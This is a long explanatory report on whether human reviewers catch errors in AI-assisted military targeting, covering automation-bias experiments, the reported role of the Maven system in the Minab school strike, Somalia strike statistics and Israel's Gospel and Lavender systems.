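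People sometimes catch a machine's mistakes. Sharma's *Human-in-the-loop Dilemmas* gives the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a warning system reported incoming American missiles. Petrov correctly judged that the system had malfunctioned. He had reason to doubt the warning because it showed only five missiles, far fewer than he expected in a real first strike, and ground radar had not picked up any.

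When true cases are rare, even good reviewers miss many errors. In the earlier screening example, 900 of the 10,890 people flagged belong to the armed group. If reviewers spot 90% of the false flags and wrongly clear 10% of the members, 810 members and 999 other people remain on the list, so more than half of the approved names are still wrong. At ten minutes a name, the checks would take one person about 45 working weeks.

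### What a reviewer needs

To catch an error, a reviewer needs enough time, evidence that doesn't come from the system, the authority to refuse, and feedback on past mistakes.

Whitworth said Army leaders wanted a unit to be able to choose or dismiss a thousand targets in an hour. At that rate, a team of 20 would have 72 seconds for each target if only one person looked at it. Reports from Gaza describe reviews of about 20 seconds, though others dispute those reports. Software also increases the number of targets to review. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, gives a hypothetical example in which people identify a hundred legitimate targets in a year and an AI system generates fifty a day.

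Even with plenty of time, a reviewer needs independent evidence to check the output against. Rereading the phone records behind a suspect's score mostly repeats the software's work, while live video of the house or a report from a person nearby could contradict the score. The software may also have removed alternatives before the review starts. War on the Rocks (2026) warns that AI can narrow the options long before a commander is aware that anyone has made a choice.

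Reviewers have the authority to refuse only if their refusal stops the action. At Kenwood High School, reviewers cancelled the alert, but the police came anyway. Officers may also have this authority formally but be penalised for using it, for example if their superiors judge them by the number of targets they process. Habit can also lead people to accept the machine's decision, as it did in the fatal Patriot missile accidents of 2003, when crews normally used the automated settings.

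Reviewers in targeting get little feedback and may never learn that a nomination they approved was wrong. Improving a system can also make its reviewers less likely to catch the errors that remain. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?*, found that people made more errors of automation bias with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied.

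### What experiments have found

Automation bias can lead a person to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the software raised no alarm (an error of omission). Most experiments on military decisions have tested only errors of commission.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked volunteers to play the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, volunteers saw eight pictures of possible targets for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol on each picture marking it as enemy or civilian. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the volunteer had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the volunteer answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile. The robot warned that it could be wrong, but the volunteers didn't know that its answers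 were random.

When the robot disagreed, the 135 people in the first experiment changed their answer 58% of the time, and the 423 in the second did so 67% of the time. Accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41% in the second. People changed their answers almost as often when the robot replied in a text box as when it talked and gestured like a person.

The task was designed to leave people unsure, and their average confidence in their first answers was only about 55 out of 100. In the second experiment, they also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. An unsure person is right to defer to a more reliable partner, but these volunteers had no evidence that the robot was reliable. They were also not drone crews, so the results are a poor guide to how often military reviewers would defer.

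*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, right or wrong, labelled as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. After AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. People also switched more often in harder rounds and when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested. These rates include switches to correct advice, so they measure how much people relied on the adviser, not how many of its errors they missed.

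*What is Human in Judgment?* compares 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, tested in May 2025, with 702 civilians of similar age and education who took the same test in the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%. Those percentages also count rounds in which the advice was right. When it was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8% of the time and civilians 18%. The cadets had scored better in practice and knew more about AI, but the gap remained after adjustment for both. Military training may explain the gap, though the experiment can't prove that.

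A much larger study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026) by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Shereshevsky, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the system than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky writes that the study found no evidence of automation bias, but calls for caution because it is a single study with clear limitations. Being less willing to approve strikes also doesn't show that reviewers catch errors, since a reviewer who rejected a fifth of all AI nominations at random would be more cautious but no better at picking out the wrong ones.

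For *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues showed videos to officer trainees in Australia. Each video showed a person holding either a firearm or a harmless object, such as a phone. Some videos had labels like those an AI system would add, and some of these labels were wrong. The labels had no significant effect on the decision to shoot, either for the 54 trainees who saw clear footage or for the 27 who saw blurred footage, though samples this small could hide a moderate effect. The trainees could also look at the object for themselves, while Holbrook's volunteers had only a memory of a symbol. Together with the West Point results, this difference suggests that people resist wrong advice better when they have evidence of their own.

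There is less evidence on senior officers. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges to study what makes them trust AI, but did not test whether they notice its mistakes. Few experiments have tested whether intelligence analysts or police officers catch AI errors.

### Why people accept wrong outputs

One reason reviewers miss errors is anchoring, which means that people tend to stay too close to a starting point, such as a recommendation. Advice from a person can have the same effect. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. When the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, 30 cadets (48%) changed their answer,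 and the rate was almost the same for both kinds of adviser. All but two of the 30 changed again when the adviser recommended protecting civilians instead. The study shows how easily advice can sway people, but it can't show how often advice misleads them, because the dilemma had no correct answer.

Heavy workloads encourage people to accept an output without checking it. In *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), a participant in a discussion of British policing was concerned that supervisors may lack the resources to watch footage from officers' body-worn cameras properly, and so rely too much on an AI's review of it.

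People also defer to signs of confidence. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested. Deferring is sensible if that description is true, but a badly calibrated confidence score of 0.9 can lead people to defer just as much when they shouldn't.

Reliance on software may also change how people judge when they work without it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, volunteers classified test items with the help of a biased AI and kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a separate fear of "moral deskilling", in which soldiers who leave hard judgements to software get worse at making them through lack of practice. This would be hard to test in a short experiment because it could take years to develop.

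When several people handle a target nomination, each may assume that somebody else has checked it. An analyst might pass on a building flagged as a barracks because a lawyer will review it. The lawyer assumes that the analyst has confirmed what the building is used for, and considers only whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. The commander sees that both have approved the strike and signs off on it, although nobody has checked whether the building is still a barracks.

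### Errors that people make on their own

People also reject good advice from machines, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In the West Point experiment, cadets kept their first answer after correct AI advice in 44% of the easier rounds, and civilians did so in 45%. This probably overstates the problem, because the cadets' figure seems to include rounds in which they already had the right answer. Under the experiment's design, cadets received AI advice in about 524 easier rounds (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9), and the 44% is a share of 516 rounds, nearly all of them.

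In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

The US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 shows that human review can fail badly even where AI is not known to have been involved. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport, and US forces expected another attack. They had intelligence about a white Toyota Corolla, and followed one for about eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The people watching mistook the water containers in his car for explosives. The missile killed Ahmadi and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

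The Air Force inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, found no violation of the law of war. He blamed mistakes in carrying out the strike, poor communication and confirmation bias, which is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. Video showed a child at the site about two minutes before the launch, though he said a viewer would have had to be looking for the child to notice.

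Before the Kabul strike that killed ten civilians, the strike team had hours of live video, which is more independent evidence than many reviewers of AI outputs get. The video didn't help because the team interpreted it in light of the original intelligence. A false tip from an informant can therefore mislead reviewers much as a false flag from software can. A fair assessment of an AI system compares it with what people would have done without it, including mistakes like the one in Kabul.

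### Which remedies work

Adding a second reviewer helps only if the two make different mistakes. If each independently misses 20% of errors, the pair misses only 4%. If the second sees the first one's approval and simply agrees, the pair still misses 20%. In flight simulator experiments, two-person crews were no better than people working alone at noticing problems the automation had missed. The second reviewer should therefore judge without seeing the first answer, and preferably from different evidence. After the Kabul strike, Said recommended giving someone on the strike team the job of challenging its conclusions. This addresses the cause he identified, but there is little evidence on how many errors it prevents.

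Another proposal is to make reviewers record their own judgement before they see the software's. Holbrook's volunteers did this and still gave way to the robot most of the time. The experiment had no group that saw the robot's answer first, so the rule may have helped a little, but it was clearly not enough. Evidence on similar techniques is mixed. Holbrook and colleagues cite a study in which prompts to think more carefully reduced overtrust in AI advice about healthy meals. But *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which tested several such techniques in AI-assisted writing, found few significant differences in how often people accepted faulty drafts. Recording first judgements is still useful because supervisors can see how often reviewers change their minds and ask them why.

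Showing reviewers the software's uncertainty or reasoning can make their judgements worse. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people who saw an AI's judgements with confidence scores did significantly worse than unaided people on the items the AI got wrong. Those who also saw its evidence and reasoning did worse too. When the AI offered help without a judgement, the drop was not statistically significant. *From Text to Trust* (2025) found that adding written AI analysis to predictions about income and reoffending made no significant difference to accuracy or over-reliance.

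*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested showing people the AI's two best answers instead of one. This raised human accuracy from 44% to 61% on questions the AI got right, but only from 19% to 25% on questions it got wrong, and the smaller rise could be due to chance. The display helped people use correct outputs but did not clearly help them catch errors. In the Israeli study, more detail removed the reluctance to approve strikes the system recommended, which is an improvement only if the recommendations are right.

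A particular unit cannot learn from these experiments how many errors its own reviewers catch. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, argues that people "are unable to perform the desired oversight functions" (quoted in Kandikatla and Radeljić, *AI and Human Oversight*, 2025) and that requiring human review can lend legitimacy to faulty software. He wants institutions to take over the main responsibility for oversight, including producing evidence that human review works before they depend on it.

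Planting test errors could help show how often reviewers catch real ones. Airport security software already adds images of fake weapons to X-ray scans and tells screeners whether they spotted the fakes. A targeting unit could add false target nominations to its review queue, with a safeguard to keep them from reaching a weapon. If reviewers caught 40 of 50, their true detection rate would probably lie between 67% and 89%. The method also gives reviewers feedback that real strikes rarely provide, and stops them from expecting every output to be right. The case for it is good, but there is little public evidence that it prevents wrong strikes. The planted errors must resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot only the fakes.

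Some indirect evidence supports giving reviewers more time. People relied more on advice in the harder rounds of Horowitz and Kahn's test, but those rounds combined less time with a more obscured view of the aircraft, so the effect of time alone is unclear. Holbrook's volunteers could study the unmarked picture for as long as they liked and still deferred to the robot, since looking longer gave them no new information. Extra time helps most when a reviewer can use it to send a second drone over the building or call a unit nearby.

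## What part did AI play in the strike on the school in Minab?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, US cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The Maven Smart System reportedly recommended the site for attack because US records still listed it as a military facility. Satellite images show that the building had become a school years earlier. Almost everything known about how the school got onto the target list comes from unnamed officials, because the Pentagon has not published its inquiry.

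### The outdated record

The school building once belonged to the neighbouring naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Erfan (2026) reports in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* that walls and separate entrances appear to have separated it from the base by 2017. A satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, a fair amount of public information also indicated that there was a school at the site.

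US databases still listed the whole compound as military. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported why, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. Erfan, whose newsletter is openly hostile to the Trump administration, recounts Bloomberg's report that an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but logged them in a system with no link to the main military intelligence database. The Los Angeles Times also described a missed note and unconnected systems, according to The Decoder, though it and Bloomberg may have relied on the same officials.

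According to Erfan's headline, the Pentagon blames AI, but the findings reported below it don't fully support that. The first finding is the outdated record, and none of the findings attributes that record to AI.

### How the school became a target

Officers at US Central Command created the target coordinates using outdated data on the site from the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), according to a preliminary finding that The New York Times reported in March. The Oman Observer republished the article as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026). Another copy, The Nightly's *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, adds that officers are expected to check older DIA data against imagery or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Military experts told Semafor it was unclear whether anyone had asked for a comparison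 of old and new images. Without one, reviewers who had only the old information had little reason to doubt it.

Officials thought the building was an arms depot, according to a Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). One person familiar with the strike told the Post that there was some confusion at first about why the building was on the target list, but would not elaborate. If the confusion arose before the attack, it was a reason to stop and check the target.

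The record was already wrong before Maven was involved. Bloomberg's sources said Maven included the school among the sites it recommended attacking on the first day, and that some CENTCOM staff trusted its recommendations too much, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Some staff also expected Maven to flag old or contradictory intelligence, but it flagged nothing at Minab. If they took the lack of a warning to mean the record was sound, this was automation bias, specifically an error of omission.

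The officials' accounts of the Minab strike describe an incorrect record, not a weapon or camera that misidentified a building. A better image detector would have helped only if someone had used it to check whether the record was still correct. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone developer nevertheless sees the strike as an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

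The pace of the campaign made such checks harder. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials who said the Pentagon used the system to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in October that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*).

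If staff worked eight-hour days and five-day weeks, Sankar's figures mean that the staff time spent planning each strike fell from about four hours to about 14 seconds. Sankar was not describing Minab, and much of the work that AI removed may have been clerical. Still, someone who spends four hours on a file might notice that it is old, which is much less likely in 14 seconds.

Specialists in preventing civilian harm might also have noticed the school, but none of them reviewed the site. According to Erfan, the Pentagon had cut these staff by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, on Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's orders. Zhang (2026) reports in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* that CENTCOM's own team went from ten people to one. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon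 also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work.

Public accounts do not identify who approved the strike or what evidence that person saw. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led CENTCOM, said on 23 October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a person made the final decision. His assessment fits Bloomberg's account that Maven informed a human decision and did not order or carry out the attack. Whether Maven in effect made the decision depends on how much the approver added to its recommendation.

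### The strike and the number of dead

Between 170 and 264 pupils were at the school that morning, according to Just Security. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that two cruise missiles hit the school, while Just Security reports that three missiles hit the compound. Only a few children inside the building survived, and they had been in the prayer room.

Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182, the figure Iranian state media gave, according to Egypt Independent. Several early articles, including Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*, put the number at 175 or more, and Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165.

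| Dead | Children among them | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 156 | 120 | O'Connor |
| 157 | 123 | UN fact-finding mission, in EconoTimes |
| At least 165 | "Many" | Michigan Public |
| At least 168 | Not stated | Information sent to the UN, July 2026, in EconoTimes |
| At least 175 | "Most" | Gizmodo |
| 182 | 168 | Iranian state media, in Egypt Independent |

The number 168 appears once as the minimum total death toll and once as the number of children killed, so someone may have confused the two. The UN mission's count is probably the best available, because it comes from an investigation rather than a government at war.

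### The unpublished inquiry

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the US was responsible, officials told Bloomberg. But on 7 March President Trump said, without giving evidence, that the strike was "done by Iran." Hegseth, standing next to Trump, said the matter was under investigation, according to ProPublica. The next day the research group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk, a US cruise missile, striking next to the school. Within days, a preliminary military assessment had found the US at fault and a formal investigation was under way.

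Investigators gave their findings to CENTCOM in April. An official quoted by Egypt Independent said the later delay was because the failures went back years and needed further examination. In May Admiral Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Two months later the findings were still secret, and members of Congress demanded their release (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026).

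By early July the administration had still not directly accepted blame for the strike, according to the Associated Press investigation *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In September a Pentagon spokesperson told Bloomberg only that the incident remained under investigation, although officials said the report had been almost complete for months. In October Bloomberg's sources said senior officials planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. It was still unpublished on 26 November, when O'Connor's article appeared.

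### Who is to blame?

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The point about the data is fair, since the outdated record came from the DIA. The point about deficiencies is weaker, because after the strike Palantir added features to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that reviewers missed. This suggests that such a check was technically possible, though adding it was not an admission of fault. If CENTCOM staff believed that Maven already did this and Palantir had never meant it to, somebody should have corrected them before the war.

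By November Palantir was stressing civilian protection. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) links this to the company's prospects in a divided Washington.

Semafor's sources blame humans, not AI. According to Futurism, officials also told the New York Times that bombing the school was "human error", whatever the inquiry found about the software. This conflicts with Bloomberg's account less than it seems to, because trusting Maven too much is also a human error. People were also responsible for cutting the staff, setting the pace and failing to correct the record.

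Claude, Anthropic's language model, was part of Maven at the time, and its role is also disputed. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. A source close to Anthropic said that Claude did not draw up target lists, according to Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*. That source has an interest in saying so, and neither claim shows whether Claude processed the record on the school. Sankar said in October that the Pentagon had since replaced Claude with other companies' models.

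The UN mission found reasonable grounds to regard the attack as a war crime, because it was directed at a civilian object. Whether a mistake can be that crime depends largely on what the attackers knew or chose to ignore, which is one reason the unpublished findings matter.

Even full publication may not establish what the software contributed. Airwars reports that the military, when asked about a US strike in February 2024, said it could not tell whether particular strikes had relied on machine learning. Unless CENTCOM kept better records in 2026, investigators may not be able to find out what Maven displayed about the school, including whether it showed the age of the record.

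### Which checks could have stopped the strike?

| Step | Check that could have caught the error | What reportedly happened |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst's note, 2019 | Copy the note into the main database | The note stayed in a separate system |
| Target coordinates | Compare the old record with recent images | Unclear whether anyone asked |
| Target list | Have software flag old or conflicting records | Maven raised no warning |
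| Civilian-harm review | Have a specialist look for schools and clinics | No specialist reviewed the site |
| Approval | Ask how old the evidence is | Unknown |

Comparing images looks like the most dependable of these checks. It required neither the analyst's lost note nor a spy inside Iran, and even an eight-year-old image would have shown the playground. It was also feasible. If each comparison took half an hour, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or ten hours each for 50 analysts. The DIA and NGA have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the US military's regional and other commands. Planners could have spread the work over the weeks before the war, at least for targets that were already on file.

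A full civilian-harm team would have been more likely to notice the school, but might still have missed it. Ten people splitting 1,000 targets would have had 100 each and would have had to choose which to examine closely. A building in a town, on the edge of a base, would have been a reasonable choice. The one person left in the team could hardly have reviewed the whole list.

Having more reviewers approve the same file would have added little, because each would have seen the same outdated record. Palantir's new features are similarly limited to finding contradictions in data that Maven receives. If they had existed in February, they would have missed the 2019 note unless someone had connected Maven to the system that held it. They might still have caught the error if they had included a comparison with recent images.

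### Would it have happened without AI?

The same mistake could easily have happened without AI. The record was wrong and the analyst's note had gone astray years before the war. US forces have also made comparable mistakes without any known use of AI. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) compares Minab with the 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people, and the 2021 Kabul strike. An even closer parallel is the 1999 US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which killed three people. US databases still listed the embassy at its old address, so checking the target against them did not reveal the mistake.

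Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties in his experience "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged." Lewis warned that AI that only copies existing military tasks can speed up this kind of error.

A longer target list is more likely to contain a mistake, even if AI makes no single target more likely to be wrong. Suppose one record in 1,000 has an error this serious that nobody catches. A list of 100 targets then has about a 10% chance of containing at least one such error, while a list of 1,000 has about a 63% chance. If CENTCOM could not have prepared so many strikes in time without Maven, the software made a mistake of this kind more likely somewhere in the campaign. But this school might have been struck even without Maven, because a supposed arms depot at a naval base might have been on a much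 shorter list too.

AI most plausibly contributed at Minab by helping a bad record pass quickly through a process with too few people left to question it. The evidence is reasonably consistent but comes mostly from anonymous officials. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review each target, and that a design flaw in a system that combines so much intelligence can cause outsized problems.

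The Pentagon could test part of this explanation by comparing the records for all the targets on the first day's list with images taken before the war. If only Minab's record was this outdated, the strike was probably a rare failure to correct one file. If dozens of records were, other schools and clinics may have escaped only by luck.

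## Does AI-assisted targeting raise or lower harm to civilians?

A single strike like the one in Minab can't show whether AI makes war more or less dangerous for civilians overall. No public data show that AI has reduced harm to civilians in any campaign, although Trump's June 2026 memorandum says that it can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians." The evidence that AI has increased civilian deaths is also weak, though there is better reason to think that it lets armed forces strike more often.

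### How AI could protect civilians

The most detailed case for AI comes from the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), a US research organisation that has studied about 2,000 incidents in which military operations harmed civilians. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) explains that in about half the incidents in Afghanistan, US troops had mistaken the civilians themselves for the target. US forces had assumed that civilians died because they were near a genuine target. More precise bombs don't prevent deaths caused by mistaken identity.

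Lewis and Ilachinski suggest starting with four tools. One could warn a drone crew when someone walks or drives towards the target, which crews often miss because they zoom in just before firing. Another could compare the latest images with those used to estimate civilian deaths and flag changes, such as an extra car beside a house. A third could detect when a drone has switched from the car it was following to a different one. The fourth could recognise a red cross or red crescent, which is hard to see through an infrared sight.

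These narrow tasks suit software, which doesn't get tired or fixate on the target. RAND's *Bridging Tech and Humanity* (2023) similarly argues that AI could fill gaps in human attention that lead to civilian harm. Lewis and Ilachinski think such tools might have helped prevent the 2021 Kabul strike, where a child was visible on video shortly before the launch.

Armed forces can reduce civilian harm when they know what causes it. In 2009, CNA analysed incidents in Afghanistan while the fighting continued, and the international force changed its rules for air strikes and checkpoints. Civilian harm fell by 20% within a year. Crootof adds that as special operations harmed civilians less often, more of the missions succeeded. People achieved these results without AI, but software might find patterns in such incidents sooner.

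The case for AI that protects civilians still rests mostly on tools that armed forces could build. Australia had tested AI that recognises protected symbols by 2022, but Lewis and Ilachinski saw no armed forces seeking new equipment to protect civilians. Little had changed in the US by 2026, according to a former Pentagon civilian-protection official writing in Just Security's *How Iran, Anthropic-DoD Dispute Show the Need for Protective AI*. The Pentagon's AI budget for the year exceeded $13 billion, but the official found no programme for AI that protects civilians.

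### How AI could put more civilians in danger

The number of civilians killed depends on both the number of strikes and the average number of civilians killed in each. Suppose 100 strikes kill an average of 0.4 civilians each, or 40 in all. If AI halves the average to 0.2 but lets a commander carry out 300 strikes, 60 civilians die. Supporters and critics of the AI could then both cite accurate figures, one for deaths per strike and the other for total deaths.

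An extra strike may prevent deaths by destroying a rocket launcher before it hits people, or by replacing an artillery barrage that would have killed more bystanders. But when a commander moves on to less important targets, each strike gains less, while the people nearby face the same danger.

Speed also leaves less time to check a target again before attacking. Lewis and Ilachinski describe a helicopter crew who saw two people digging in a road that troops often used, and suspected that they were burying a bomb. The crew didn't need to attack immediately, so they moved to look from another angle and saw that the two were children. Noah Sylvia, an AI specialist at the British defence think tank RUSI, said in its *AI at war in Iran* (2026) that the faster pace put commanders under "greater pressure to create targets more quickly."

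The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* cites about 1,700 reported civilian deaths in Iran as a reason to doubt that AI has made war precise. The number is hard to reconcile with claims of unprecedented precision, but it doesn't show whether more or fewer people would have died without AI.

### Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026, The Intercept and Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, published an attempt to measure the difference. Shabibi compared suspected US strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived there in December 2017 with those in the two years after. According to The Intercept (2020), Airwars compiles its records from military statements, local news, photos, social media and released military documents. The first three rows below use the figures in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026),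 and the last row is calculated from them.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths is due to the larger number of strikes. At the earlier average, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 are due to the higher average number of deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from roughly 9 in 64 to at least 31 in 153, but with so few strikes the difference could easily be due to chance.

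The rules for US strikes had also changed. In March 2017 Trump reportedly declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" (The Intercept, 2019). Until then, US forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Strikes surged in April, eight months before Maven arrived. Amnesty International counted 34 in the rest of 2017, more than in the previous five years combined, according to Space Daily's *Civilian deaths mount as US drone strikes in Somalia escalate* (2019).

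About half of the 64 strikes "before Maven" therefore probably took place under the looser rules. A more informative comparison would divide the four years into three periods: strict rules without Maven, loose rules without Maven, and loose rules with Maven. The rules would be the more likely cause if deaths per strike rose in April 2017 and then stayed level, and Maven would be if they rose only in 2018. But the middle period contains only about 34 strikes, so even this comparison would leave a lot of doubt.

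Reporting of civilian deaths may also have changed. US Africa Command said in 2019 that the militant group al-Shabaab had coerced residents into making false claims and circulated old or doctored footage (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019)). Amnesty had found civilian deaths in several strikes at a time when the command admitted none. As human rights groups and journalists paid more attention to Somalia, they may have recorded deaths they would have missed earlier.

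Nobody outside the US military knows which of the 153 strikes used Maven, and this is the biggest gap in the evidence. Analysts soon stopped using the early software, so it is less likely to have influenced most of the strikes. Shabibi's conclusion that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate is fair, but these figures don't show that Maven increased harm either. The Intercept's article acknowledges that it is nearly impossible to establish AI's role from so few known cases. Palantir replied that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war.

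The comparison would be harder to repeat for recent years. US Africa Command has acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia in 2026, but it stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, as DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia*.

### Two attacks linked to Maven

The 2019 attack near Barisha, Syria, is the clearest known case of an attack that resulted from an AI detection and may have killed civilians. It killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and Barakat, the friend they were driving home, lost an arm. Most US surveillance was focused on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi's compound, so without the detection by Maven, the AI system, the commander might never have known their vehicle was there.

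If the three men were farm labourers, as Barakat says, the same detection could have saved them. Lewis and Ilachinski want software to find vehicles like theirs so that troops know a civilian may have driven into the area. The commander at Barisha apparently took the vehicle as a threat. Troops had reason to fear an unknown vehicle during a raid and may have had only seconds to find out who was in it.

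The link to AI is less certain in the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in Iraq. On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack on a US base in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, then US Central Command's chief technology officer, said Maven had helped identify the targets. One strike hit a parked car a few metres from al-Rawi. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that the US military later acknowledged killing him unintentionally and sent his family a letter of condolence.

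When Airwars and The Independent asked about AI, a Central Command spokesperson first said there was "no indication" that anyone had used it in choosing this target. The spokesperson then undermined that answer by saying the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the targeting technology.

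The man's family knows only that the US military regrets his death. Proof that Maven identified the car would not show that Maven was wrong. If the car belonged to a militia, Maven identified it correctly, and the failure was that nobody noticed the man standing beside it. If it didn't, the error may have begun with the software, with other intelligence or with the people who combined the two.

### Gospel and Lavender

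Gospel, an AI system Israel has used in Gaza, searches surveillance data for buildings, equipment and people that appear to belong to an armed group. It recommends targets to an analyst, who decides whether to pass them on. Aviv Kohavi, who led the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) until 2023, said that the targeting division using it produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 war, compared with about 50 per year previously. A review of that war by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a US think tank, found that analysts had discarded the intelligence on sites they rejected, so the system had examples of targets but not of places that only looked like targets.

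Most of what outsiders know about the use of Lavender, the system that scores people, comes from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers interviewed by the magazines +972 and Local Call. The officers said that at one stage it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Ynetnews reports that the army approved its extensive use after it appeared to be right 90% of the time in a random sample. One officer said of the demand for names, "They were always pressuring us, to provide more targets."

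A 10% error rate across the whole list would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked. The true number could be higher or lower, depending on who counts as a militant. According to the extract in Longreads (2024), Lavender sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to an armed group. A checker using a broad definition of a militant would have counted some of them as correctly marked.

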